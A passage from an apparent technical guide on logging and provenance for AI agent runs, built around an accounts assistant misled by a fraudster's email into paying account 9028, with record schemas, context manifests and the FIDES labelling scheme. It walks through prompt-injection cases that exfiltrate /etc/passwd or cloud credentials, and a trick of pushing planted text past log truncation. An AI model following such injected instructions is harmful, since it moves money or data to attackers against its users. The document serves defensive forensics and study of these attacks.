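4. A second language model reads the linked trace as a security analyst would, and returns a written assessment with a confidence score.

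Suppose the model replies with a command to download a file, and 200 milliseconds later a descendant of the agent runs `curl` with the same address. Process lineage, timing and matching arguments all link the command to the reply, and the link is probably right. Each signal can fail, though, so Zheng and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the three together establish causal relationships "definitively". Lineage identifies the agent but not the reply. Timing can be ambiguous because two sub-agents working in parallel can both receive replies within the same half-second. Argument matching fails when a script assembles the address while it runs. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, point out that a job the agent schedules for an hour later falls outside both the time window and the process tree.

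Even a correct link only connects the model's reply to the action. An investigator also wants to know whether untrusted text influenced that reply. The captured request can show that the model received the text, but the second language model has to judge whether the text had any influence.

Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without:

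| Task | Without | With | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure of "less than 3%" comes from the average, 2.9%. The paper used three runs and gave no measure of spread, so the 1.1-second difference in the writing task could easily be due to variation in how fast the model replied. Bao and colleagues later timed AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs each, and measured overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Both sets of figures suggest an overhead of a few percent, but they differ on which task has the highest.

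To test detection, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page whose hidden prompt led it to read `/etc/passwd`, a file listing the machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the page fetch to the file transfer, and merged them into 37. The second language model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal.

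This shows only that the method can work on a real coding agent. The researchers planted a single attack and knew where to look for it. They report no harmless builds and no series of attacks, so the false-alarm and miss rates are unknown. Reducing 521 events to 37 saves reading time, but they don't report how many of the links were correct or whether the merging lost anything. The attack was also conspicuous, since building a C project gives no reason to send out a list of accounts. If the user had asked the agent to pay a supplier, a payment in that supplier's name to the wrong account would look much more like the user's task.

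### Why outside capture can't supply the labels

A gateway or a kernel probe captures bytes, which aren't enough to establish who wrote them. A model gateway would copy E17 and S4 in full, and a tool proxy would also record which server returned each one, but neither would record who can write to the mailbox or the supplier database.

People have to supply that information as policy. The company turns its boundary table into lookup rules based on what the capture point can observe, and updates them whenever the table changes. A tool proxy can look up a label by server and tool name, and an operating-system monitor can use the web domain or file path. One rule is enough for `lookup_supplier` because every result comes from the same group of authors. For `read_email`, the rule also has to check the sender and separate quoted text from new text. If the mail tool discards the headers before it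 returns the message, a proxy behind it can't recover them, and the whole result has to carry the outsider label. Changing the tool to return the headers is usually better than guessing the sender from the text.

The marks that operating-system monitors put on files and processes are easy to mistake for trust labels. Agent-Warden marks any file that a process in the agent's lineage writes, and any process that later reads the file. When a marked process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, even if no data passed between them. The mark connects a file or process with the agent's activity, but a file gets the same mark whether the agent saved the company's payment rules or a stranger's email in it.

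### Content and actions that escape capture

Some model providers run tools such as web search on their own servers. The harness sends one request and gets back a finished answer, but the pages the model read never pass through the customer's network. The customer can log only what the provider includes in its reply. If the task doesn't need such tools, the customer can avoid these unlogged reads by switching them off. If the task does need them, the customer should mark the answer in the log as possibly containing outside text.

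The vendor runs the whole harness for a hosted agent, so the company depends on the events that the vendor exports. The settings for exporting them are easy to get wrong. For example, a settings file on employees' computers doesn't configure Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud. Administrators can configure most of those sessions through centrally managed settings, but sessions that employees start by tagging Claude in a shared Slack channel need separate variables in their cloud environment. Without those variables, the company could have no record of what the agent did in those sessions, even if it logs every laptop.

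The model's reasoning is often missing as well. Claude Code's telemetry redacts extended thinking even when an administrator has asked for raw requests. The loss is tolerable for this log because a model's account of its reasons is weak evidence anyway, and exposure and content match don't require it.

Truncation does more harm because it can remove the line an investigator needs. Claude Code leaves out prompts and tool content by default. Even when an administrator turns them on, its record of tool output omits PDFs and images, and error messages go into a separate event with its own setting. It also cuts most content at 60 KB and individual tool arguments at 512 characters, so an attacker could push the planted line past the cut by making an email long enough. Saving raw requests to files avoids the 60 KB limit. If content must be cut, the record should show that it was, as Claude Code's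 does by including the original length. Otherwise, an investigator who searches for 9028 and finds nothing can't tell whether the number was never in the email or was in the part that was cut.

An agent that can run shell commands can send a file to a website without calling any MCP tool, so a tool proxy records nothing. A model gateway records the command, but a command such as `python build.py` doesn't show what the script does. Claude Code passes a trace identifier to the commands it runs so that their telemetry can join the agent's trace. This helps with the company's own scripts, but an attacker has no reason to make a script emit telemetry, so only operating-system capture covers an attacker's script reliably.

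### Which combination to use

| Deployment | Main record | Add | What will probably still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own harness | Logging inside the harness | A model gateway and tool proxy; an operating-system monitor if the agent can run commands | Content read by provider-run tools |
| Third-party coding agent | A model gateway that the agent can't avoid | An operating-system monitor, a proxy for MCP tools, and the vendor's telemetry | Author details that the tools discard |
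| Hosted assistant | The vendor's exported events | A proxy in front of the company's own tools, and the logs of the systems behind them | The assembled context, and whatever the vendor leaves out |

A company that builds its own harness should log inside it, because that is the only place it can record the author details and the pieces of each context together. Comparing that log with records from the gateways can help catch errors in it. Dai and colleagues compared harness records with a ledger kept outside the harness, using rules they had fixed in advance. They found 64 of the 66 alterations they had made and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The ledger needed to be only slightly larger than the harness records.

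A record of model traffic isn't enough on its own. In another experiment, the same researchers changed a test result from failed to passed before it reached the model or the record, so the false result appeared in the model traffic too. The test process's exit code, reported by the operating system, revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For the accounts assistant, the bank's own list of transactions can provide a similar independent check. Because the assistant runs no commands, an operating-system monitor would add overhead but little useful information.

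A company can't easily change the harness of a third-party coding agent, and the agent's most dangerous tool is usually the shell. The gateway records the model's context, and the operating-system monitor records what the shell commands did. The vendor's telemetry is still worth collecting because it records things the other two don't, such as whether a person approved each action. The eBPF capture that the operating-system monitor uses isn't available on macOS or Windows, but it works there if the agent runs inside a Linux virtual machine.

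For a hosted assistant, the first question is whether the vendor's export contains any content. The export from Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, includes approvals and API requests and links all the events that follow from one prompt. Whether those events include prompt text, replies and tool inputs depends on a setting that administrators can manage on each device. A proxy in front of the company's own tools records what the assistant requested and received, whoever runs the harness, but it can't record what the assistant read elsewhere. If the vendor exports no content either, the company could prove that the assistant paid account 9028 but never find out where the account number came from, which is a good reason not to give such an assistant a payment tool.

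## Deciding what each record contains

The capture code can cover the whole Norwood run with four kinds of record: one for each piece of incoming content, one for the input to each model call (the *context manifest*), one for each outgoing tool call, and one for each write to memory or a file.

### Fields that every record needs

Each record needs its own identifier, the run's identifier, a sequence number, a time, and the name and version of the program that wrote it. The harness should generate the identifiers itself instead of reusing incoming ones, such as an email's Message-ID header. The sender's software writes that header, so a fraudster can copy one from a genuine email. For an email, the record should also include the mail server's item number, which is a safer pointer back to the mailbox.

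Harnesses sometimes give inputs short names for the model to cite, such as "in-3" in Yun and colleagues' bank-transfer cases. The log has to store each short name next to the input's identifier.

Sequence numbers help put records in order because clocks on different machines disagree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents that also tags tool calls running at the same time. When two results arrive together, the order in which the recorder received them doesn't show which one led to the next step.

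All of this should go into separate, named fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared structured field queries with plain text search on synthetic agent logs. When they looked up decisions by guardrails (automatic checks that allow or block an action), every record returned by the structured query was relevant, compared with 1.3% of those returned by text search. For delegations, 7.7% of the text search results were relevant. The real gap is probably smaller, because a practised investigator would refine a text search, but even a much smaller gap would matter.

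### Content entering

The record for E17 might look like this, where T1 is the assistant's call to `read_email`:

```json
{
  "record": "content_in",
  "id": "E17",
  "run": "R52",
  "seq": 8,
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:03Z",
  "recorder": "harness 3.2",
  "source": {
    "channel": "accounts mailbox",
    "item": "mail-77120",
    "fetched_by": "T1"
  },
  "claimed_author": "billing@norwood.example",
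  "possible_authors": "anyone who knows the mailbox address",
  "label": {
    "value": "outsider",
    "reason": "the sender line is only a claim",
    "policy": "boundary table, version 8"
  },
  "original": {"sha256": "5e0c...", "copy": "store/5e0c"},
  "versions": [
    {"id": "E17.a", "made_by": "html-to-text 2.1",
     "characters": 1840, "sha256": "91bd...", "copy": "store/91bd"}
  ]
}
```

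The source field has to be specific enough for someone to find the item again. For a web page, that means the final address after any redirects. For a database row, it means the table, key and row version.

The record stores the claimed sender separately from the group of people who could have written the email. It also includes the reason for the label and the version of the boundary table used to assign it. If the company later discovers that version 8 mislabelled a source, it can find every record that relied on version 8 and add corrected labels without changing the originals. An email with a forwarded section needs a separate entry for each part.

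The `sha256` values are hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the exact content. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent security with sample log entries, suggests logging hashes instead of raw content to protect privacy. So does *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). With a hash, an investigator can confirm that a surviving copy of the email is the one the assistant read. But nobody can search a hash for "9028", so establishing a content match requires a stored copy, which the company then has to protect and pay for.

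The `versions` field lists each version the harness made from the original. Here, a converter turned an HTML email into 1,840 characters of text. Zhang and colleagues recommend counting invisible characters, comparing raw text with a normalised copy, and checking text extracted from images to find instructions that attackers have hidden. A log that kept only the cleaned text would lose invisible characters that might have revealed the attack. If it kept only the original, an investigator would have to guess what the model received, because that can depend on the converter's version.

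Other transformations need slightly different details. The record of a truncated text should give the range of characters the harness kept. For a translation, the log should store both texts, because a search for the original wording won't find the translated version. Summaries need the most care because the harness usually uses a model to write them, so an instruction hidden in the email could alter the summary before the assistant reads it. The summarising call therefore needs its own context manifest.

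For each document that a search returns, Zhang and colleagues also want the record to include the document's rank and a hash of each snippet. An unexpected change in a snippet's hash can reveal an unauthorized edit to the document. The harness should write a record for every document the search returned, including those it later discards.

### The context manifest

The record for E17 establishes that the email reached the harness, but not that the model received it. The harness may pass on only three of the ten documents a search returns, or a length limit may cut off the end of a long email. In a long run, the harness may drop or summarise early messages to make room, so an email that was in the context for the second model call can be gone by the thirtieth. Because exposure can differ from call to call, an investigator needs a list of what went into each one.

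M3 is the model call that chose the payment. Its manifest, and the records after it, leave out the time and the recorder to save space:

```json
{
  "record": "context_manifest",
  "id": "M3",
  "run": "R52",
  "seq": 13,
  "model": "example-model-2026-10",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.7},
  "pieces": [
    {"ref": "P1",    "role": "system",    "part": "all"},
    {"ref": "D2",    "role": "tool list", "part": "all"},
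    {"ref": "U1",    "role": "user",      "part": "all"},
    {"ref": "M1",    "role": "assistant", "part": "all"},
    {"ref": "E17.a", "role": "tool",      "part": "1-1840"},
    {"ref": "M2",    "role": "assistant", "part": "all"},
    {"ref": "S4",    "role": "tool",      "part": "all"}
  ],
  "left_out": [],
  "request": {"sha256": "c41a...", "rebuilds": true},
  "reply": {"sha256": "7f22...", "tool_calls": ["T3"]}
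}
```

P1 is the standing instructions, D2 is the set of tool descriptions, and M1 and M2 are the model's two earlier replies. Each piece has its own record, so the manifest doesn't need to repeat labels or text.

The `part` field can show that a value did not reach the model through a particular item. Suppose the harness passed only the first 1,000 characters of an email to the model, and the account number came at character 1,210. The manifest would then give "1-1000" for E17.a. That part of the email would have been in the context, but the account number would not, so the model must have got 9028 from somewhere else. The ordinary log of the run might look the same as if the model had received the whole email.

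The order of the pieces gives their positions. Zhang and colleagues want the position of outside text recorded because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end of the prompt. A very long tool result can also push the standing instructions beyond the range that the model attends to effectively. In M3 the supplier record comes after the email, so the email wasn't the last thing the model read, but it could still have influenced the model.

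Earlier replies matter because they can carry outside text into later calls. If the harness had dropped E17 before M3, but M2 contained the sentence "Norwood's new account is 9028", the email would have reached M3 indirectly. An investigator could follow the reference to M2, open that call's manifest and find E17. The `left_out` field lists each piece that the previous call had and this one doesn't, and why the harness dropped it.

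To set the `rebuilds` field, a program assembles the pieces in order, adds the harness's fixed formatting, and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the request the harness sent. If the hashes match, the manifest accounts for everything in the request. A mismatch means some text got in without a record, perhaps because a plug-in added a line. A company with a model gateway can take the request's hash from the gateway, so a faulty harness is less likely to pass the check by accident.

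The record includes the exact model version and settings so that someone can later rerun M3 without the email. It also lists the tool calls in the reply because, as SWE-agent showed, a harness may reject or discard calls that the model requested. With this list, a reader can spot requested calls that have no tool-call record.

### Tool calls leaving

The payment needs two entries, one before the harness sends the request and one after the bank answers:

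```json
[
  {
    "record": "tool_call",
    "id": "T3",
    "run": "R52",
    "seq": 14,
    "chosen_in": "M3",
    "tool": {"name": "instant_payment", "server": "bank",
             "version": "4.1", "definition_sha256": "0ad9..."},
    "requested": {"payee": "Norwood Printing", "account": "9028"},
    "sent": {"payee": "Norwood Printing", "account": "9028"},
    "policy": {"decision": "allow", "version": "payments 5"},
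    "approval": {"status": "not required"}
  },
  {
    "record": "tool_result",
    "id": "T3.r",
    "run": "R52",
    "seq": 15,
    "result_of": "T3",
    "status": "accepted",
    "bank_reference": "88120",
    "content_in": "B6"
  }
]
```

If the harness logged a payment only afterwards and crashed while waiting for the bank, the money could move without leaving any trace in the log. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif's draft requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the system. But the draft uses the same `outcome` field for entries written before and after the action. In the earlier entry, "success" means that a policy check allowed the action, while in the later one it means that the action worked. A search for "success" that ignores the phase could therefore count a payment that the bank refused. Using separate fields for the decision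 and the result avoids this problem.

The record stores the arguments twice because harnesses sometimes change what the model requested. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise use one field for the action the model proposed and another for the action that ran.

A tool's version number doesn't reliably show whether the tool has changed. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that a tool's behaviour can drift from its published description, and recommends tying each tool to its identity, version, source registry and a hash of its definition. The hash can reveal that a server has altered the description without changing the version number, but it won't detect a change in the server's behaviour if the description stays the same.

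Nobody approved T3. If someone had, the record would need the approver's identity, the time and the exact prompt on the screen, all of which Bindschaedler and colleagues ask for. The prompt matters most and is easy to leave out. If the screen asked only "Pay Norwood Printing?", the approval would show that an employee wanted to pay the supplier, but not that anyone had looked at account 9028. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues object to bare "allow this action?" prompts and want people to see the arguments and the sources behind a request.

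The bank's answer goes into the context of the next model call, so it is also content entering and gets its own record, B6.

T3 has no field for what caused it, such as `"derived_from": "E17"`, because the harness doesn't know the cause. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a calendar invitation asks an assistant to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the trace describes the arguments of the resulting request as derived from untrusted content. They can say this because they invented the example. In a real run, the harness would know only that the invitation was in the context when the model made the request, and the manifest already records that.

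Wang and colleagues distinguish established links between evidence and a claim from "candidate" links, which rest only on a path that content could have taken. They also treat how a record was produced as a separate attribute. A log can apply both ideas by keeping inferences out of the original records. If a matching program later finds the value 9028 in both E17.a and T3, it should write a new entry that names both records, the method and the program's version.

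### Writes to memory and files

The assistant saves N1 by calling `save_note`, so the save gets a tool-call record. The note also needs its own record, because next month's run will start from it, and an investigator working backwards from that run needs to trace the note to the call that wrote it. Some harnesses also save conversation summaries without a tool call, and those would otherwise leave no record.

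The memory record should contain:

- the store and key, or the path of the file
- whether the write created, replaced, extended or deleted something
- a hash and stored copy of the new content, and the hash of whatever it replaced
- the model call and tool call behind the write
- the trust label, with its reason and policy version
- the expiry date, if there is one

When a later run reads the note, the harness compares the note's hash with the one in N1's record. If they differ, somebody has changed the note since the assistant wrote it. This is especially likely in a shared folder, where anyone with access could have edited the file.

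Chen and colleagues give a sample memory entry with most of these fields. In their example, an agent reads a project's configuration file and saves a note that the user prefers a certain testing tool. The tool-call entry labels the file's content "workspace-scoped", which describes where the file is but not who could have written it. The memory entry labels the note "user-preference:trusted", so it now counts as the user's own preference, even though anyone able to change the project's files could have written the line it came from. The entry names the policy that permitted the write, but has no field for why the note's label is more trusted than the file's.

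The memory entry's timestamp is also about a second earlier than that of the file read it cites. Chen and colleagues present both entries as simplified illustrations, so the error is harmless there. In a real investigation, it would make the memory entry look older than its source. A sequence number would show the correct order.

### Telling "no crossing" from "not observed"

If an investigator finds no record of any web page in run R52, the assistant may not have read one. It is also possible that the model provider ran a web search on its own servers, that someone had switched off logging for the browser tool, or that the monitoring system kept only one run in ten to save money. The investigator's search returns nothing in all four cases, but only the first rules out the web as a source.

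A good record format doesn't guarantee a complete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all. Gaps in the sequence numbers can reveal a lost record, but not an event that never reached the recorder, because that event was never assigned a number.

The log therefore needs a statement of coverage. At the start of a run, the recorder should list every channel in the boundary table, mark each as observed, partly observed or not observed, and give a reason for any that is not fully observed. If coverage changes during the run, for instance because a gateway restarts, the recorder should write a new statement. At the end of the run, it should record the number of items from each channel, including zeros. Sharif's draft has an opening and a closing record for every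 session, which would be natural places for the initial statement and the final counts.

For R52, the closing statement might give "accounts mailbox: observed, 1 item" and "web pages: observed, 0 items". If the provider's search tool had been available, the second line would have to be "web pages: not observed, provider-run search". An investigator could then conclude only that the log doesn't show whether the assistant read any web pages, not that it read none. If another system keeps its own count, such as the mail server's access log, someone can compare that count with the one in the closing statement.

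The same rule applies to individual fields. A missing `approval` field in T3 could mean that the payment needed no approval, that nobody had answered the request, or that this version of the harness didn't record approvals. T3 has "not required" instead. If the recorder can't fill a field, it should write "unknown" and the reason.

### What published schemas ask for

Several of these fields come from published proposals, which overlap a good deal in what they ask about tool calls and much less on everything else:

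| Proposal | Content entering | Input to the model call | Tool call | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Document identifiers, ranks, snippet hashes, source, author or connector, freshness | Raw prompt; position of outside text | Format of the output; whether it reads like an instruction | Whether later steps reuse intermediate outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels on a tool's inputs and outputs | Hash of the context behind a policy decision | Plan step, arguments, permission token, policy version, result, side effects | Signed entry with its session, source tool and label |
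| Surapani and colleagues | Tool outputs; a source label on every input | Links to earlier steps | Task, authority, redacted arguments, state of the delegation, policy decision | Source label on each entry |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Retrieved sources, with content hashes | Sources and earlier tool outputs that the action used | Proposed and actual call, guardrail version, approval, effects, code versions | No separate record |

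All four nearly specify a context manifest. Recording the position of outside text is useful only if the log also shows how much of that text reached the model. A hash of the context can verify a saved copy of the model's input, but it can't recover the input if nobody saved a copy. A list of the sources that an action used comes closer to a manifest, but it still doesn't distinguish a whole email from its first thousand characters.

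In a scenario from Chen and colleagues, a coding agent has to summarise a project's GitHub issues. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. Without manifests, the log records both tool calls, but each looks normal and nothing connects them. Manifests would show the issue in the input to the call that requested the credentials, and the credentials in the input to the call that sent them out. That wouldn't prove the issue caused the theft, but an investigator would know within minutes which text to examine.

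Some of the proposed fields deserve lower priority. Zhang and colleagues propose a classifier to check whether a tool's output reads like an instruction. The result could help someone sort through thousands of records, but E17 could pass such a check. A log that includes the result should also store the classifier's version and keep the result separate from the trust label.

Surapani and colleagues say that, of their fields, links between steps take the most resources to record and query at scale. The references in a manifest take fewer resources than links that need later analysis, because the harness already tracks which pieces it put into the request.

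There is little evidence about which fields investigators need in practice. Chen and colleagues checked ten agent-security benchmarks and found that none tested whether actions and memory writes had verifiable sources or whether an audit format was complete. They describe their own sample entries as illustrative and not ready to deploy. Bindschaedler and colleagues' queries are a start, but they looked up safety checks and delegations in synthetic logs and didn't involve a dispute about who wrote an email.

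### What existing log formats can hold

Most companies would rather add fields to a format they already use than invent one. The formats differ in maturity, and fields with promising names often describe something other than the origin of content:

| Format | Status | Nearest field to origin or trust | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry generative AI conventions | In development, with no official release by 21 August 2026 | Message role; data-source identifier | Neither identifies who could have written the text |
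| OCSF, AI operation profile | Released in version 1.8.0, March 2026 | `ai_role` | Describes what the AI was doing, such as retrieving or generating |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual IETF draft, second version August 2026 | `trust_level` | Rates how well the agent has proved its identity |
| W3C PROV-DM | Full recommendation since 2013 | `wasAttributedTo` | Names an author, not a group of possible authors; has no scale of trust |
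| Model Context Protocol annotations | `openWorldHint` in use; trust annotations only a draft proposal | `openWorldHint` | Applies to a whole tool, and the tool's server sets it |

**OpenTelemetry** comes closest to a manifest, because its list of input messages preserves their order. In OpenTelemetry's example, each tool result includes the identifier of the call that produced it, so an investigator could trace the text of E17 back to `read_email`, though not to the author. Earlier versions wrote one event for each message. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced these with combined lists because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search. But the change also removed an obvious place to attach a label to each message. Later versions added details of tool calls, fields for the Model Context Protocol and a record for retrieval.

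The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. A log that uses them should record which version it followed, or an investigator may not be able to interpret the fields a year later.

**OCSF**, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, is a common format for security events. In lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a listing generated from a later development version (1.9.0), the AI operation profile has two parts, one for the model and one for the message context. The listed message context fields cover the AI's role, the application, the service, token counts and identifiers, but not the message's author. OWASP, a software security organisation, has an extension for agents, but its example puts the tool call, the session and the model under the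 heading `unmapped`. This keeps the information, although a standard OCSF search may not be able to use it.

Among the IETF drafts, the *Agent Audit Trail* has the most misleading field name for this purpose. Its `trust_level` field rates the agent, from L0 for no cryptographic identity to L4 for full mutual authentication with continuous monitoring. The accounts assistant could be rated L4 while reading a fraudster's email, and the record of the payment would then show the highest trust level.

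A related draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), proposes a format for sessions and messages. Another IETF draft describes an architecture that would link a user's intent to the delegation, the authorisation and the action. These are all proposals, so a company that adopts one should expect it to change.

**PROV-DM** is a general vocabulary for the history of data, useful mainly for its precise verbs. In its terms, the call M3 *used* E17.a, and T3 *was generated by* M3. The harness can record both statements directly. A program that exports the log should not use PROV-DM's *was derived from* to connect T3 to E17 merely because the email was in the context. Writing that E17 *was attributed to* Norwood would present the sender's claim as a finding.

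A company using the Model Context Protocol can save a tool's hints alongside its own labels, marking the hints as the server's claims. The protocol's authorisation rules cover the connection between client and server, as Surapani and colleagues explain, so they help establish whether the assistant may use a mail tool, but not who wrote the mail.

Converting logs to a common format doesn't help with authorship either. Microsoft's schema for its Sentinel security product puts events from many agent platforms, including model calls, tool use and messages between agents, into one format. This makes it easier to search across platforms, but conversion can't add a list of who might have written an email if the original platform never recorded one.

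A company with its own harness will probably find it simplest to keep the four record types as the master log and export a reduced version to its existing monitoring system. If it wants a single format, Sharif's draft can hold the extra fields, because programs that follow it should preserve unknown fields in the part of a record that describes the action. The draft also recommends keeping each record under 64 KB and requires validators to reject any over 256 KB. A manifest that lists references will usually fit within these limits, but one that includes the full text of every email may not.

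## Marking which tool calls were exposed to untrusted content

Once every piece of content has a trust label and every model call has a manifest, a program can work out which tool calls were exposed to untrusted content. It needs only the log, so it can do this during the run or months later.

### The least-trusted-input rule

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a conference talk on securing agents, Brauchler gives the usual rule that a language model deserves trust "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". The untrusted text may well have no effect on the reply, but the harness can't tell which parts of the context shaped it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

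To apply the rule, a company has to rank its labels. For the accounts assistant, the levels could be developer (5), user (4), staff (3), partner (2) and outsider (1). If *t*(*p*) is the level of a piece of content *p*, the level of a model call *M* is:

*t*(*M*) = min *t*(*p*), taken over every piece *p* in *M*'s manifest

Everything *M* outputs, including its tool calls, gets the level *t*(*M*) and keeps that level when it appears in a later manifest, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FIDES, expresses the same rule in Denning's terms by combining the labels of all the messages so far.

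In the Norwood run, the rule gives these results:

| Model call | Least trusted piece in its manifest | Level | What it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | The bank's description of `instant_payment` | 2 | `read_email` (T1) |
| M2 | The email, E17 | 1 | `lookup_supplier` (T2) |
| M3 | E17 and the reply from M2 | 1 | `instant_payment` (T3) |
| M4 | E17 and the replies from M2 and M3 | 1 | `save_note` (T4), which writes N1 |
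| M5 | E17 and the replies from M2 to M4 | 1 | The message to the user |

The bank writes one of the tool descriptions, so even M1 is below the user's level and the company has to choose a cut-off. Here, a call counts as exposed if its level is 1. T1 is not exposed, but every later call is. M2's reply also has level 1, so T3 would still have been exposed if E17 had been dropped before M3. In a later run that reads N1, all calls after that read are also exposed.

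The supplier record, S4, is harder to label. In Costa and colleagues' version of the rule, a tool result also inherits the label of the call that fetched it. E17 was in M2's context when M2 issued the lookup, so S4 would drop to outsider level even though only staff can edit it. This makes sense for a defence, since an attacker could steer the agent to the wrong record. In a log, it would overwrite a correct statement about who wrote S4. It is better to keep S4's label as "staff" and use the mark on T2 to show that the lookup was exposed.

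The minimum also discards a lot of detail. Because each record lists the possible authors, a program can also merge those lists, as Costa and colleagues describe. For M3, the merged list would include the developers, the bank, the employee, the supplier database's editors and anyone who knows the mailbox's address.

### What a mark establishes

The mark on T3 shows that E17 was in the input when the model chose the payment. E17 is therefore a possible cause, and an investigator knows to read it. The mark doesn't show that the content of T3 matches E17 or that E17 influenced the choice.

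The absence of a mark can be a stronger finding than its presence. T1 has no mark, so if the log is complete and its labels are right, no outsider's text in the context could have influenced the decision to open the mailbox. This requires that M1's manifest account for the whole request and that every piece in it have a known label. If the provider had run a web search during M1, or if one piece had been labeled "unknown", the log should record T1's exposure as "unknown" instead of "not exposed".

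A call correctly marked "not exposed" can still have an outside cause that never passed through the model's context. For example, a fraudster could have phoned the employee and asked for the payment.

### Why the rule marks too much

Suppose each step of a run has a 20% chance of reading untrusted content, independently of the other steps. The chance that a ten-step run reads none is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The other 89% of runs are exposed by the end, although runs read untrusted content in only two steps on average.

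The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives average task lengths of about 3.5 steps for the AgentDojo benchmark and 7.1 for its own. At the same 20% rate, 54% of runs of AgentDojo's average length would be exposed, compared with about 80% of runs of AgentDyn's.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often broad labels flag harmless calls. The researchers ran an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. In the tasks it completed, the agent needed approval for an average of 48 calls when it had to ask before every consequential action, such as a payment. With broad labels, it had to ask only about calls that failed a policy check, but it still needed approval for an average of 32. Someone relying on the labels would therefore have found about two-thirds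 of the harmless calls suspicious.

Over-marking also occurs outside the model. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that keeps one label for everything a command does. If a command reads a staff file and an outsider's file and writes two reports, both reports get the outsider's label, even if one of them used only the staff file.

A company can make broad marks more useful without changing how the agent plans. If each mark lists the untrusted pieces, an investigator can look for calls exposed to one piece, such as E17, and start with the most dangerous sinks. Starting each task with an empty context also helps, as long as the harness doesn't carry over a summary of the previous task.

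Some proposals would also make the labels more precise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. Costa and colleagues point to work by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those messages alone. The second reply can have a narrower label because the model generated it without the other messages.

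### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the model

FIDES narrows the mark by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context unless the model asks for it:

1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context so far.
2. If a field would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_email_0.body`.
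3. The model can pass that name to another tool. FIDES inserts the text just before the call, so the argument has its own label, separate from the label on the decision to make the call.
4. The model can also send a question about the variable to a *quarantined model*, a separate model with no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
5. If the main model has to read the text itself, it can open the variable, but from then on its context counts as untrusted.

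In the Norwood run, the main model would be told that an email had arrived but would not see its body. It could look up S4 and pay account 4471, and the payment would not be marked as exposed. Or it could have the quarantined model extract the account number from the email, then pass that number to the payment call without seeing it. The log would then show that the model chose the payment without exposure and that the account number came from an outsider's email. The plain least-trusted-input rule can't record those two facts separately.

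Sometimes the main model needs a fact from the hidden text before it can continue, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but refuse free text. A yes-or-no answer can't carry an injected instruction, but it can still affect whether the agent sends a payment. A log should therefore mark the next call as exposed and record that the exposure was limited to a yes-or-no answer.

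Brauchler's talk has a similar example, where one model reads product reviews and passes only a raincoat's identifier to the model that can buy it. Instructions in a fake review can't reach the buying model, but the review could still determine which coat that model buys.

*Language-Based Agent Control* allows a little more freedom. The isolated model can call tools that its own label permits, and the main model's label falls only if the main model opens the result.

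#### How well it works

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and acting on what it read. With the checks switched on, none did. An ordinary agent with broad labels and the same checks also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer tasks on average when there was no attack:

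| Task group | Ordinary agent, no checks | Broad labels with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an agent using broad labels, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 model. It did worse on the travel tasks because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables.

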